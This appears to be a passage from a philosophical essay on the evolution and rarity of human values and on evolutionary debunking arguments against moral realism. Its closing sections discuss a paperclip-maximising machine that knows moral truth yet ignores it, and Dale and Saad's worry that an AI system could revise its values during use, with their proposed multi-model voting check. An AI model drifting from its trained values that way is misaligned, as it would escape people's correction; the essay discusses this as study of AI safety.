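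Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, doubted that these animals were trying to help. They gave 13 chimpanzees a peg to release. For six, releasing it unlocked a box so that a chimpanzee in the next room could get food. For the other seven, releasing it locked the box. At first the two groups released the peg in 83 and 86 per cent of trials respectively, but both soon lost interest. After training, when the food was for themselves, the chimpanzees released the peg almost every time this unlocked the box and never when it didn't. With a partner in the next room, they again made no distinction between helping and hindering.

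Tennie and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees may help by accident, because they like handling an interesting object. They also point out that caregivers had sometimes rewarded chimpanzees for handing things back. Their design is better than the earlier ones, which gave the animals no chance to do harm with the same action. But a test with 13 animals could easily miss a modest wish to help. It may also matter whether the partner asks. Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009), in *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, put pairs of chimpanzees in adjacent booths and gave each the tool the other needed. They found that the chimpanzees would pass a tool to a partner that requested it.

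Children share food more readily than chimpanzees do. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* describes an experiment in which two partners worked together for food and one of them ended up with most of it. Children gave their partner enough to make the shares equal, but chimpanzees did not. *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff, 2020) reports that 19-month-old infants repeatedly handed appealing food to a stranger.

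Some comparisons exaggerate the difference. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* points out that in one well-known test, two-year-olds chose an option that also fed an adult only when she said aloud that she wanted the food, which no chimpanzee's partner could do. Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and in *Bonobos Share with Strangers*, many bonobos alone with a pile of food chose to open a door and let in a bonobo from another group. They lost some food but gained company, so generosity may not have been the only motive.

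### What human societies praise

Human values might vary so much between societies that there is no common set for other species to share. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* They think morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they predicted that seven kinds of cooperative behaviour would count as good everywhere. They searched anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, chosen to represent every region of the world. They found 962 passages that recorded a moral judgment of one of the seven behaviours, and 961 of the judgments were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands where, according to one report, people admired open theft because it showed dominance and a refusal to be intimidated by other people's power.

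The table gives the share of societies in which they found each value, and the related conduct that they mention in other animals.

| Value | Share of societies | Related conduct in other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% | Deferring to whoever had something first |
| Helping family | 78% | Favouring relatives |
| Helping the group | 73% | Forming stable alliances |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | Cooperating with those that cooperate |
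| Respecting superiors | 58% | Giving way to stronger rivals |
| Bravery | 53% | Displaying strength in contests |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% | Reacting badly to unequal treatment |

The low figure for fairness may reflect a narrow definition, since a passage counted only if it described people settling or preventing a dispute by dividing something. The near-perfect agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the coders treated any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Anthropologists are more likely to use such phrases where people approve.

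In a published comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people also moralise about things that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead. He added that rats and dogs cooperate, presumably without any idea of right and wrong. So cooperation in an animal doesn't by itself show that the animal has a morality.

With that caution, care for kin and some form of reciprocity look widespread in nature. Concern for strangers looks much rarer. None of the seven values covers it, and some conduct that counted as helping family or group, such as avenging a relative or going to war, harms strangers. The reports contained plenty of praise for generosity, but Curry and colleagues often couldn't tell whether it applied to outsiders. They also list hospitality among the moral phenomena they have yet to explain, so concern for strangers may be more common among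 humans than their results suggest.

Concern for other species is probably the rarest of all. A chimpanzee may hand a stick to a human, but only humans are known to make rules against cruelty to other species. They apply those rules unevenly and kill around eighty billion land animals a year for food.

### Bees with a conscience

Darwin expected any social animal with enough intelligence to acquire a sense of right and wrong, but he thought that what the animal considered right would depend on how it lived. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he imagined humans reared under the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would then think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees kill drones, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

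In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), Michael Ruse and E. O. Wilson imagined an intelligent alien species that regards cannibalism, incest and the killing of parents as highly moral. They argued that if our moral sense came from a particular evolutionary history, a different history could have produced rules we would find repugnant.

Both examples show that people can describe such minds, but not that evolution could produce them, much less that it often does. For instance, a species whose members all tried to kill their parents would have trouble raising young, unless its young needed no care.

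Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer a more detailed story about how human kindness arose. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest roughly these steps:

1. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and each had a brain much like everyone else's. So they could work out what others would do by imagining themselves in the others' place.
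2. The brain didn't fully separate imagined feelings from real ones. People therefore wince when somebody else drops a rock on their toe.
3. Feelings for friends, lovers and relatives evolved before our ancestors could calculate whom it paid to help. These feelings blurred together into a goodwill that can extend to anyone.
4. Much later, some cultures taught that all human beings have equal standing. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Christian universalism helped to end slavery, and that it may have spread because it gave Christians a reason to convert distant peoples.

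Any of these steps might have gone differently. An alien species that was good at mathematics before it lived in large groups might have evolved to track relatedness exactly, and to help others only on that basis or by explicit agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be sad, but not shocked, if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about beings like us. They think an artificial mind is even less likely to care, because it doesn't start with a humanlike brain it can use to model human feelings.

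They present the first three steps as a guess, and there are rival guesses. The primatologist Frans de Waal traced empathy to parental care, because mothers that responded to their infants' distress raised more young. If he was right, empathy could arise wherever young animals depend on their parents, and would be less of an accident.

The fourth step also makes universalism look more fragile than it was. In China in the fifth century BC, Mozi taught impartial concern for everyone. The Buddha taught compassion for all living things in India, and the Stoics regarded all people as citizens of one world, so universalism didn't depend on Christianity. But these thinkers were all human and none of them abolished slavery, so universalism may come easily to human beings without easily changing how they live.

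### Why some values might recur

Curry and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect some agreement even with aliens. The problems of cooperation that they describe arise for any beings that can gain by working together and lose by being cheated. Suppose two beings meet repeatedly. Each time, either can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*, and there is a probability *w* that they will meet again. Each helps as long as the other did so last time. A cheat who takes the benefit once and never pays gets *b*. Two beings who keep helping each other expect to get (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) each. Cheating doesn't pay if that is more than *b*, which simplifies to

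*wb > c*

If helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives 4 to the recipient, reciprocity can hold as long as the chance of meeting again is above one in four. Nothing in the calculation is specific to humans, so it applies equally to intelligent squid. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness.

The formula also shows where agreement is likely to end. If two beings will never meet again, *w* is zero and neither has a reason, under the formula, to help the other. Nor is there a reason to help those with nothing to offer in return, such as most animals and people not yet born. On this argument, reciprocity should be common among intelligent species, but concern for those who can't repay need not be, and beings that keep every agreement among themselves could still treat visitors as food.

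In *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, a summary of a talk, Robert Richards makes the bolder claim that a radically different alien morality is impossible, and that we can't even coherently conceive of one. Richards, who defended an evolutionary ethics based on concern for the community, agrees with Darwin that our moral capacity evolved, but thinks its judgments are objective and bind everyone.

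His earlier work suggests how he could answer Darwin. If acting morally means acting for the good of the community, then bees that kill their brothers to save the winter stores follow the same basic moral principle as people who ration food in a siege, only in different circumstances. Donald Davidson's work on interpretation offers further support. He argued that we can make sense of speakers only by assuming that they agree with us about a good deal. If aliens applied a word to nothing that we consider wrong, we would have no grounds for translating it as "wrong".

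Both arguments restrict what we should call a morality, but not what aliens might do. If a species felt bound by rules that ignored the good of its community, Richards could say that it had no morality, but that wouldn't make the species any less real or dangerous. A principle that each community should pursue its own good is also compatible with killing everyone outside that community.

Advanced species might also become more alike over time. In *Evolution Won't Go Away*, an essay for Cato Unbound, the anthropologist Jerome Barkow quotes Robin Hanson's argument that a species millions of years ahead of us would have adapted to conditions that are much the same everywhere. Hanson expects such aliens to be neither friendly nor hostile in general, but very good at judging when friendliness or hostility would serve their ends. Barkow replies that time alone does not change a species without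 selection pressures, and points to sharks, which have been around for some 450 million years. He thinks a species would also hesitate to redesign its basic psychology, because its descendants would become alien to it. He says very old xenophobes might just have become efficient at extermination.

Hardly any evidence bears on who is right. All known life shares a common ancestor, so even the animals on Earth aren't independent trials. Humans are the only species known to argue about values. We can't infer how common our values are from the fact that one species has them, because anyone who asks how common their own values are will find at least one species that has them. Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 1 per cent reflects their attitude more than any measurement, and someone who guessed 50 per cent would have no better evidence.

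### What rarity gives us reason to expect

Suppose some human values, such as concern for strangers, are rare. People draw at least three conclusions from this. Some expect that other products of nature won't bring about what we value. Others think our values are parochial and should yield to a wider standard. Still others think the rarity of these values makes them more worth protecting.

The conclusion about what to expect is a prediction, and the argument for it is short:

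1. Few of the kinds of mind that nature produces care about the things we care about.
2. Minds seldom bring about things that they don't care about.
3. So most kinds of mind won't bring about the things we care about.

Here "the things we care about" only refers to a list, which might include the welfare of strangers and the relief of pain in other species. Someone who cared about nothing on the list could accept the whole argument, so the argument does not depend on any premise about what is good.

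The argument needs both of its factual premises. The second has exceptions, since bees pollinate orchards without caring about fruit. Aliens that loved only their own children might still have happy children, and most people would consider that good. The prediction is therefore stronger for kindness to outsiders than for happiness.

It also applies less directly to minds that people have helped to shape. A child has a human brain and grows up among humans. An AI system trained on human writing doesn't have a human brain, but it isn't a mind picked at random from those nature might produce. We can't tell from figures on meerkats and chimpanzees whether such training is enough to give a system humane aims.

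### Whether rare values should give way

People who call human values parochial often have the size of the universe in mind. It contains hundreds of billions of galaxies, so it can seem absurd to insist on the preferences of one species of ape. To conclude from this that our values should give way, they need another premise, such as that values have more authority the more kinds of mind hold them.

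That premise is hard to believe. If explorers found that ninety-nine out of a hundred intelligent species saw nothing wrong with eating visitors, they would have no reason to think that they ought to be eaten. Such wide disagreement might make us less sure of our own view if the other species were in a good position to know what is right, but whether they are is a question about moral knowledge, not about how many minds agree.

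A standard can also be "wider" in the sense that it covers more beings. Henry Sidgwick held that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. That standard is wider than ordinary human loyalties, but it is close to the concern for strangers and other species that seems to be rare. A person who wants a standard that covers everyone therefore can't find it by adopting whatever most minds want. Sidgwick thought reason supported his principle directly, and someone who agrees with him should widen their concern whether or not any alien shares it.

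The philosopher Guy Kahane examined the feeling of smallness itself in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2014). He argues that it confuses size with value. Whether something is significant depends on how much value it has compared with everything else in view. A simple way to put this is

our share of the value = *v*/(*v* + *V*)

where *v* is the value of life on Earth and *V* is the value of everything elsewhere. If the rest of the universe is lifeless and nothing there matters in itself, *V* is zero and our share is the whole, however many galaxies there are. If a million other worlds each have as much of value as ours, our share is about one in a million. Kahane concludes that if we are alone, we may have immense cosmic significance.

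*v* is the same on either supposition. A child's pain is just as bad if there are children on other worlds, so even real insignificance wouldn't be a reason to stop caring about it. And if nothing has any value, *v* is zero too, and there is no wider standard for us to defer to.

### Whether rarity makes values more worth protecting

Kahane's argument is about the rarity of valuable *things*, such as the lives of thinking and feeling beings, so it doesn't support the view that human values should be protected because they are rare. The universe could be full of beings whose lives are valuable but who don't share our values. Our values would then be rare even though value was common. His argument also assumes that our lives have value, rather than deriving this from how unusual they are.

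A value's rarity doesn't make it worth keeping. If only one person alive knew a certain method of torture, that would be no reason to teach it to someone else. Some human values, such as a taste for humiliating people in public, might be both rare and bad, and their rarity would be welcome. Care for one's children is common among mammals, but that doesn't make it less worth keeping.

Once people have some other ground for thinking a value good, rarity can make its loss worse, because nobody else is likely to make up for it. Suppose that humanity would one day bring about 100 units of something good in its part of the galaxy. If humanity died out, another species might settle there instead, with a probability *p* of bringing about just as much. The expected loss is then

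100 × (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.5, the expected loss is 50 units, and if *p* is 0.01, it is 99. This is the best argument for protecting rare values, and it relies on both the prediction about other minds and a judgment that the 100 units are worth having. Without that judgment, the calculation would apply equally to 100 units of paper clips.

Some people would add that unique things deserve special care, as the last speaker of a language might feel about its songs. This is a reasonable additional value judgment, but it gives us a reason to protect unique things only if they are also valuable for other reasons.

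### Human values as products of nature

A defender of natural standards can reply that this discussion sets human values against nature, even though nature produced them. If natural selection led to kindness once, perhaps kindness is part of the direction in which evolution is heading. Yudkowsky and Soares advise anyone persuaded by such a theory to take it to an evolutionary biologist known for quiet competence, explain that the world may depend on it, and listen to the answer.

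Nature produced human kindness, so people who thought kindness was impossible without a designer should change their minds. But this one case gives us no reason to expect nature to produce kindness again, just as winning a lottery once gives a person no reason to expect another win. The best evidence for a trend is probably the fall in violence that Gómez and colleagues found in societies with a state. But that fall happened within one species, which already had human sympathies and could build courts, so it is weak evidence about what other species would do.

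The reply could also mean that people who stand up for human values are siding with nature after all. They are siding with something nature produced, but that would be true whatever they sided with. Beissinger and Berg (2024), in *Eviction-driven infanticide and sexually selected adoption and infanticide in a neotropical parrot*, studied small parrots in Venezuela over many years. When a parent died and a new partner moved in, the newcomer was as likely to adopt the chicks as to attack them. Males that adopted went on to nest with the widow and began breeding earlier than their competitors. Selection can favour either response, so a person who hopes the newcomer will feed the chicks isn't getting that preference from selection.

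## Whether an evolutionary origin discredits values

Even if natural selection doesn't give values authority, an evolutionary origin might undermine the authority they have. A mother who learns that she loves her children because loving parents left more descendants may wonder whether she has any better reason to love them. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, this kind of doubt is justified because a belief or value loses its support once people know its evolutionary origin.

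A belief's origin can't show that the belief is false. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover somebody gave you a pill that makes people believe this. The belief is in fact true, since one species of baobab is native to Australia, but you no longer have grounds for holding it. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for a belief without providing evidence against it.

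*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* sets out the usual argument about morality, which compares natural selection to a pill that gives people a belief about baobabs regardless of whether it is true. People who believe that parents should care for their children will probably raise more of them, so selection would spread the belief whether or not it was true. On this argument, people who hold the belief because of selection aren't justified in thinking it true. Someone who took the pill could check the belief about baobabs in a book by someone who never took it, but everyone who has written about morality is a product of natural selection.

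### What Ruse and Joyce conclude

Ruse and E. O. Wilson wrote in 1985 that ethics is "an illusion put in place by natural selection" to make people cooperate. Ruse accepts that people have moral feelings, but he thinks it is an illusion that these feelings correspond to something outside us. Even if evolution explains why people would believe in objective duties whether or not any existed, it doesn't follow that none exist. Similarly, learning that hot air makes travellers see water in the desert doesn't show that the desert has no water.

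According to Walsh, in *Evolutionary Ethics without the Error*, Joyce's argument has an epistemic part and a metaphysical part. The epistemic part is that selection for helpful dispositions explains why people believe in moral obligations, without requiring any to exist. This leaves moral believers in the position of the person who took the pill. The metaphysical part is that moral obligations are supposed to bind people whatever they want, and no natural property could do that. Joyce needs both parts to reach an error theory, the view that there are no moral facts and that people who make moral claims are mistaken. Walsh replies that people's *experience* of moral reasons as binding is enough to explain the force of those reasons, so moral properties don't also have to bind every possible agent regardless of its psychology.

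### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street's target is moral realism, not morality. She thinks that many of our value judgments are true, and asks how this could be so if their truth doesn't depend on us. The argument of Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had a very large influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence was related to independent truths about value or that it wasn't.
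3. If it wasn't, most of our value judgments are probably false, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it was, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths. This is a poor scientific explanation, because a better one is available.
5. So realists can't give an acceptable account of how selection and moral truth are related.

Street supports the first step by comparing common judgments with their opposites. People almost everywhere think that a kindness is a reason to do something kind in return, and hardly anyone thinks it is a reason to do harm. Creatures that attacked their helpers or avoided their own children would have left few descendants. In her account, selection acted on tendencies simpler than opinions, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks. She doesn't claim that people inherit opinions through their genes, but she thinks our considered judgments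 would have been very different if those simpler tendencies had been different.

In the third step of her argument, Sharon Street compares relying on selection to lead us to moral truth with setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat may arrive, but only by luck. Suppose there are six moral questions with two possible answers each, and selection pushed us towards answers regardless of their truth. If each of our answers had an independent, even chance of being right, the probability of getting all six right would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Nobody can really assign such probabilities, and many realists think that basic moral truths could not have been different. But our answers could have been different, so realists still have to explain why they match the truths.

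The fourth step concerns Derek Parfit's suggestion to Street that selection favoured our ability to respond to reasons just as it favoured speed in cheetahs. Street calls this the tracking account. On her alternative, the adaptive link account, a value judgment works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove. Judging that a child's hunger is a reason to feed the child links the hunger to feeding, which keeps the child alive whether or not the judgment is true.

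Street thinks the adaptive link account is simpler than the tracking account, because it doesn't assume independent moral truths. It also makes clear how the judgments helped our ancestors. An animal that fails to notice a predator may get eaten, but failing to notice an independent moral truth poses no similar danger. The adaptive link account also explains judgments that many people now reject, such as that outsiders deserve worse treatment, which the tracking account can't explain as recognition of a moral truth.

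Some realists defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it are flawed. Ethical naturalists are in the best position to use the account. If moral facts are, say, facts about which practices let people live together, it is easy to see why noticing them would have helped our ancestors.

Street answers that the same problem arises when naturalists try to find out which natural facts are the moral ones. They start from moral judgments that seem secure, such as that Hitler was depraved, and those judgments have the same evolutionary history as the rest. A naturalist could say instead that our attitudes determine which natural facts are the moral ones. That would escape the dilemma, but Street classifies the view as anti-realist.

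### Whether reflection can correct the course

People reflect on their inherited leanings and sometimes reject them, which may let them correct for evolution's influence. Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But when people reflect on a value, they test it against other values they hold. If selection distorted all their values, she argues, the ones they use to test the others are distorted too.

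Her answer is convincing against anyone who relies on consistency alone, since a man who cared only about his own clan could be consistent. It is less convincing if selection influenced some values much more than others. Dale and Saad report an argument by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer that evolutionary explanations undermine egoism but not universal benevolence. Selection would hardly favour giving a stranger's good the same weight as one's own, so perhaps people arrived at that principle by reason.

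A value that selection doesn't explain may still be mistaken, because culture and accident produce errors too. Universal benevolence also seems to extend the concern for others that people already had. A person who began with no concern for anybody would not arrive at universal benevolence just by removing contradictions.

Realists can also argue that moral insight may be a by-product of some other ability, just as people are good at astrophysics although selection never favoured astrophysicists. Street replies that astrophysics extends abilities that helped our ancestors learn about their physical surroundings. Realists would have to say which ability moral insight extends, and why that ability had anything to do with moral truth. She thinks moral insight could no more have appeared by accident than the human eye could. This comparison assumes that moral insight is a specialised faculty,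 so a realist who thinks it is ordinary reasoning about what to do can reject it. But that reasoning needs premises, and evolution may have influenced those too.

### Enoch and the goodness of survival

David Enoch accepts that moral truths don't cause our beliefs and that our beliefs don't make moral claims true. For Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, the challenge is then to explain why the two match. He offers what he calls a pre-established harmony. Leibniz used this phrase for things that agree without affecting one another, like two clocks that a clockmaker has set to the same time. In Enoch's explanation, survival does the work of the clockmaker:

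1. Survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection favours value judgments that lead people to survive and reproduce.
3. These are mostly judgments in favour of things that promote survival.
4. Because survival is good, things that promote it are often good.
5. So selection has pushed people towards value judgments that are often true.

The belief that parents ought to feed their infants spread because infants who ate survived. Their survival was good, so the belief is true, even though its truth played no part in its spread. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation because a third thing, in this case survival, connects the belief with the truth. This explanation doesn't make fitness the standard of value, since survival need only be one good among many.

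The explanation depends heavily on the first premise. Suppose selection has led people to approve of 100 kinds of action, 80 of which promote survival. If survival is good, and nine-tenths of those 80 are good as a result, at least 72 of the approvals are correct. If instead survival is bad, and nine-tenths of the 80 are bad as a result, at least 72 of the approvals are mistaken, even though the evolutionary history is the same. People would have evolved to think survival is good in either case.

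Critics therefore accuse Enoch of assuming what he needs to show. Klenk (2017) explains in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* that this charge isn't decisive, since people can't check any of their basic ways of forming beliefs without relying on some of the beliefs formed that way. Someone who doubts her mathematics might calculate the 42nd decimal place of pi and compare her answer with the correct one, 9, but she needs mathematics to know that 9 is correct.

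Still, some circular checks are worthless. A man who grew up in a cult could reason that the leader's teachings are true, that he learned his beliefs from the leader, and that his beliefs are therefore reliable. Andrew Moon tried to explain when it is legitimate to rely on a doubtful faculty. He imagined a pill that makes the minds of 95 per cent of those who take it unreliable. Moon thinks you can go on trusting your own mind after taking the pill if a trustworthy scientist told you beforehand that you are immune.

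Klenk doubts even this. Suppose Anton is immune and Bert isn't, but the pill gives Bert an equally vivid false memory of a scientist telling him he is immune. Neither can tell by introspection whether he is the immune one. Klenk also concludes that moral realists don't meet Moon's conditions. No one could have learned that survival is good before selection began to shape human minds.

Realists have a better reply, which is to ask what debunkers themselves may assume. If everyone must set aside all moral beliefs, nobody has any idea what the moral truth is, so nobody can say that selection has led people away from it. If people may keep some moral beliefs, the belief that survival is somewhat good is as safe to keep as almost any other. This is a strong answer to the claim that evolution shows our values to be mistaken, but it gives less positive reason to trust them, because Enoch doesn't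 explain why people were lucky enough to start from a true premise.

### Whether other knowledge would fall too

Biologists rely on eyesight and memory, which selection shaped along with values, so an argument that discredited everything selection shaped would discredit biology too. Street avoids this result for perception by accepting the tracking account there. The best explanation of why it helped to notice cliffs is that there were cliffs people could fall off.

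*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) gives the common response that if Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief, and that it is much less credible that our reasons for belief depend on our attitudes. Street thinks her dilemma can be extended to reasons for belief.

That extension makes her argument less neutral than it first appears. She prefers the adaptive link account partly because it is simpler, and so assumes that simplicity counts in favour of a theory. If simplicity counts only for people whose attitudes make it count, someone who firmly preferred complicated explanations would have no reason to accept her argument. In practice, nearly everyone who argues about evolution shares her standards.

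### Pain

Realists often say that pain, at least, is bad whatever anyone's attitudes are. Street replies that patients who take certain drugs report feeling the same sensation as before but no longer minding it. If "pain" means only the sensation, it would be odd to insist that a patient who had come to enjoy it still had a reason to stop it. If "pain" means a sensation that the sufferer minds, its badness depends on the sufferer's attitude. Either way, she concludes, pain isn't bad independently of all attitudes.

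A realist can accept the second meaning without giving up much. A burned dog minds its burn without having any beliefs about what is good. On this view, facts about value depend partly on what creatures feel but not on what anyone believes about value. That may be enough independence for many people who call themselves realists.

### Value from the standpoint of those who value

Street thinks evolved creatures get many truths about value right, because those truths depend on the creatures' own attitudes. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes. Then some creatures began to value things, and those that valued their own survival and their young tended to last. On her account, breaking a leg is bad because people mind it and still mind it after thinking it over.

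Her main example of such a view is constructivism. In the version she describes, a person has a reason to do something if their judgment that they have this reason would survive when they tested all their value judgments against one another. People can therefore be wrong about value. For example, a man who thinks that outsiders deserve less is mistaken if this judgment would not survive scrutiny against everything else he values.

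Constructivism doesn't give authority to reproductive success, the supposed target of selection. A couple who adopt a stranger's child have reason to cherish it if their love survives their own reflection, whatever the effect on their fitness. But the view also applies to people with less kind values, so someone who still cared only about having descendants after full reflection would have reason to pursue that goal.

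Allan Gibbard gave a more alarming example, an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make people suffer and whose values are perfectly consistent. According to constructivism, this Caligula has reason to torture people and makes no mistake in doing so. In a 2009 paper, Street accepted this but stressed that such a person would be very unlike a real human being. Other people would still have reasons of their own to stop him. Even so, most people think he would be wrong about something, not just that his values conflict with theirs.

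People who are convinced that Caligula is mistaken have good reason to reconsider realism. If they accept it, they have to believe either that selection tracked moral truth or that human beings started in the right place by luck. Both conclusions are uncomfortable, and the evolutionary evidence doesn't settle which is worse.

### Human values and paperclips

Carlsmith illustrates the realist's problem with a standard example from writing about AI, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Some realists say that moral truths lie entirely outside nature and never affect it. Carlsmith argues that these realists have no reason to think nature gave the true values to humans rather than to the machine. On their view, humans and the machine are on "the same moral footing".

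A third-factor explanation doesn't remove this difficulty. The machine could reason that paperclips are good, that its training favoured judgments that lead to more paperclips, and that its judgments are therefore often true. Humans and the machine would each reject the other's first premise.

Other realists think that moral truths do affect what people believe, through reason. Carlsmith points out that these realists should then expect sufficiently intelligent aliens and machines to agree with us about morality, as they presumably would about mathematics. This view explains how people could be right about morality without being lucky, but the prediction is bold and there is hardly any evidence for it. A more cautious realist can say that such minds would know what is good without caring about it. That may be true, but then a machine could know the moral truth and still turn everything into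 paperclips.

A recent exchange suggests that explaining how moral beliefs come to be true may not settle how to live. Suppose two communities guide their lives by different words, and each describes its own category correctly. Timothy Williamson suggests in *Good as Usual* (2025) that they might still disagree about whose distinction is more natural, meaning which one better fits the real divisions in the world. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) compares this with scientists choosing between sets of concepts, but thinks that conclusions about what is good or what we should do are different. This seems right, because a community could learn that another's word marked a more natural category and still wonder whether to live by it.

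### Choosing values for AI systems

Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments matter to people who design AI systems, even if the arguments turn out to be unsound. They begin with an ambitious version, in which evolution has left all our values deeply mistaken and we have no way to correct them. If so, nobody can make even a reasonable guess about which values to give a machine. Telling it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, wouldn't help, because choosing that instruction also relies on a value judgment.

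Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible. Narrower ones could affect particular decisions. Suppose designers plan to give a machine everybody's combined preferences. They may have grounds to exclude any that come from an evolved hostility to outsiders. And if people discount the interests of digital minds only because our ancestors never had the chance to cooperate with any, the designers would have less reason to leave those minds out.

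Even if constructivism is true, a belief's evolutionary origin could still count against it. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If her belief would not survive reflection on the facts, including facts about how it evolved, then she is mistaken by the constructivist's test.

A capable AI system might also come across debunking arguments by itself. Designers could try to remove the premises from its training data, but these are scattered throughout biology and philosophy, and the system could probably reconstruct them. If it first encountered the arguments after training, its values might change while it was in use. Teaching it to respond to the arguments is also risky. If it learned to distrust values because of where they came from, it could start to distrust its own, which it got from people.

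Dale and Saad therefore prefer systems that change their values too little over systems that change them too much, as long as people can correct the systems later. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from many mistakes but not from adopting a goal that destroys her future. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. A debunking argument that persuades one member might not persuade the others.

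They suggest a simple trial with three copies of GPT-4. Designers would train one to reason as a utilitarian, another as a believer in strict moral duties and the third as a defender of common sense. Next, they would show all three fabricated evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected with moral truth. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary. They would pass the trial if at least one voted against the killing.

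This test is only a proposal, and three copies of one model might share the same blind spots. Dale and Saad also suggest varying the members' architecture and training data. They acknowledge that the design suits only situations where doing nothing for a while is safe, which rules out driving on a motorway. The case for caution also depends on the assumption that losing the future would be far worse than delaying an improvement. That is a value judgment, so the ambitious argument would undermine it too. In the practical part of their paper, Dale and Saad therefore assume that designers can somehow answer that argument.
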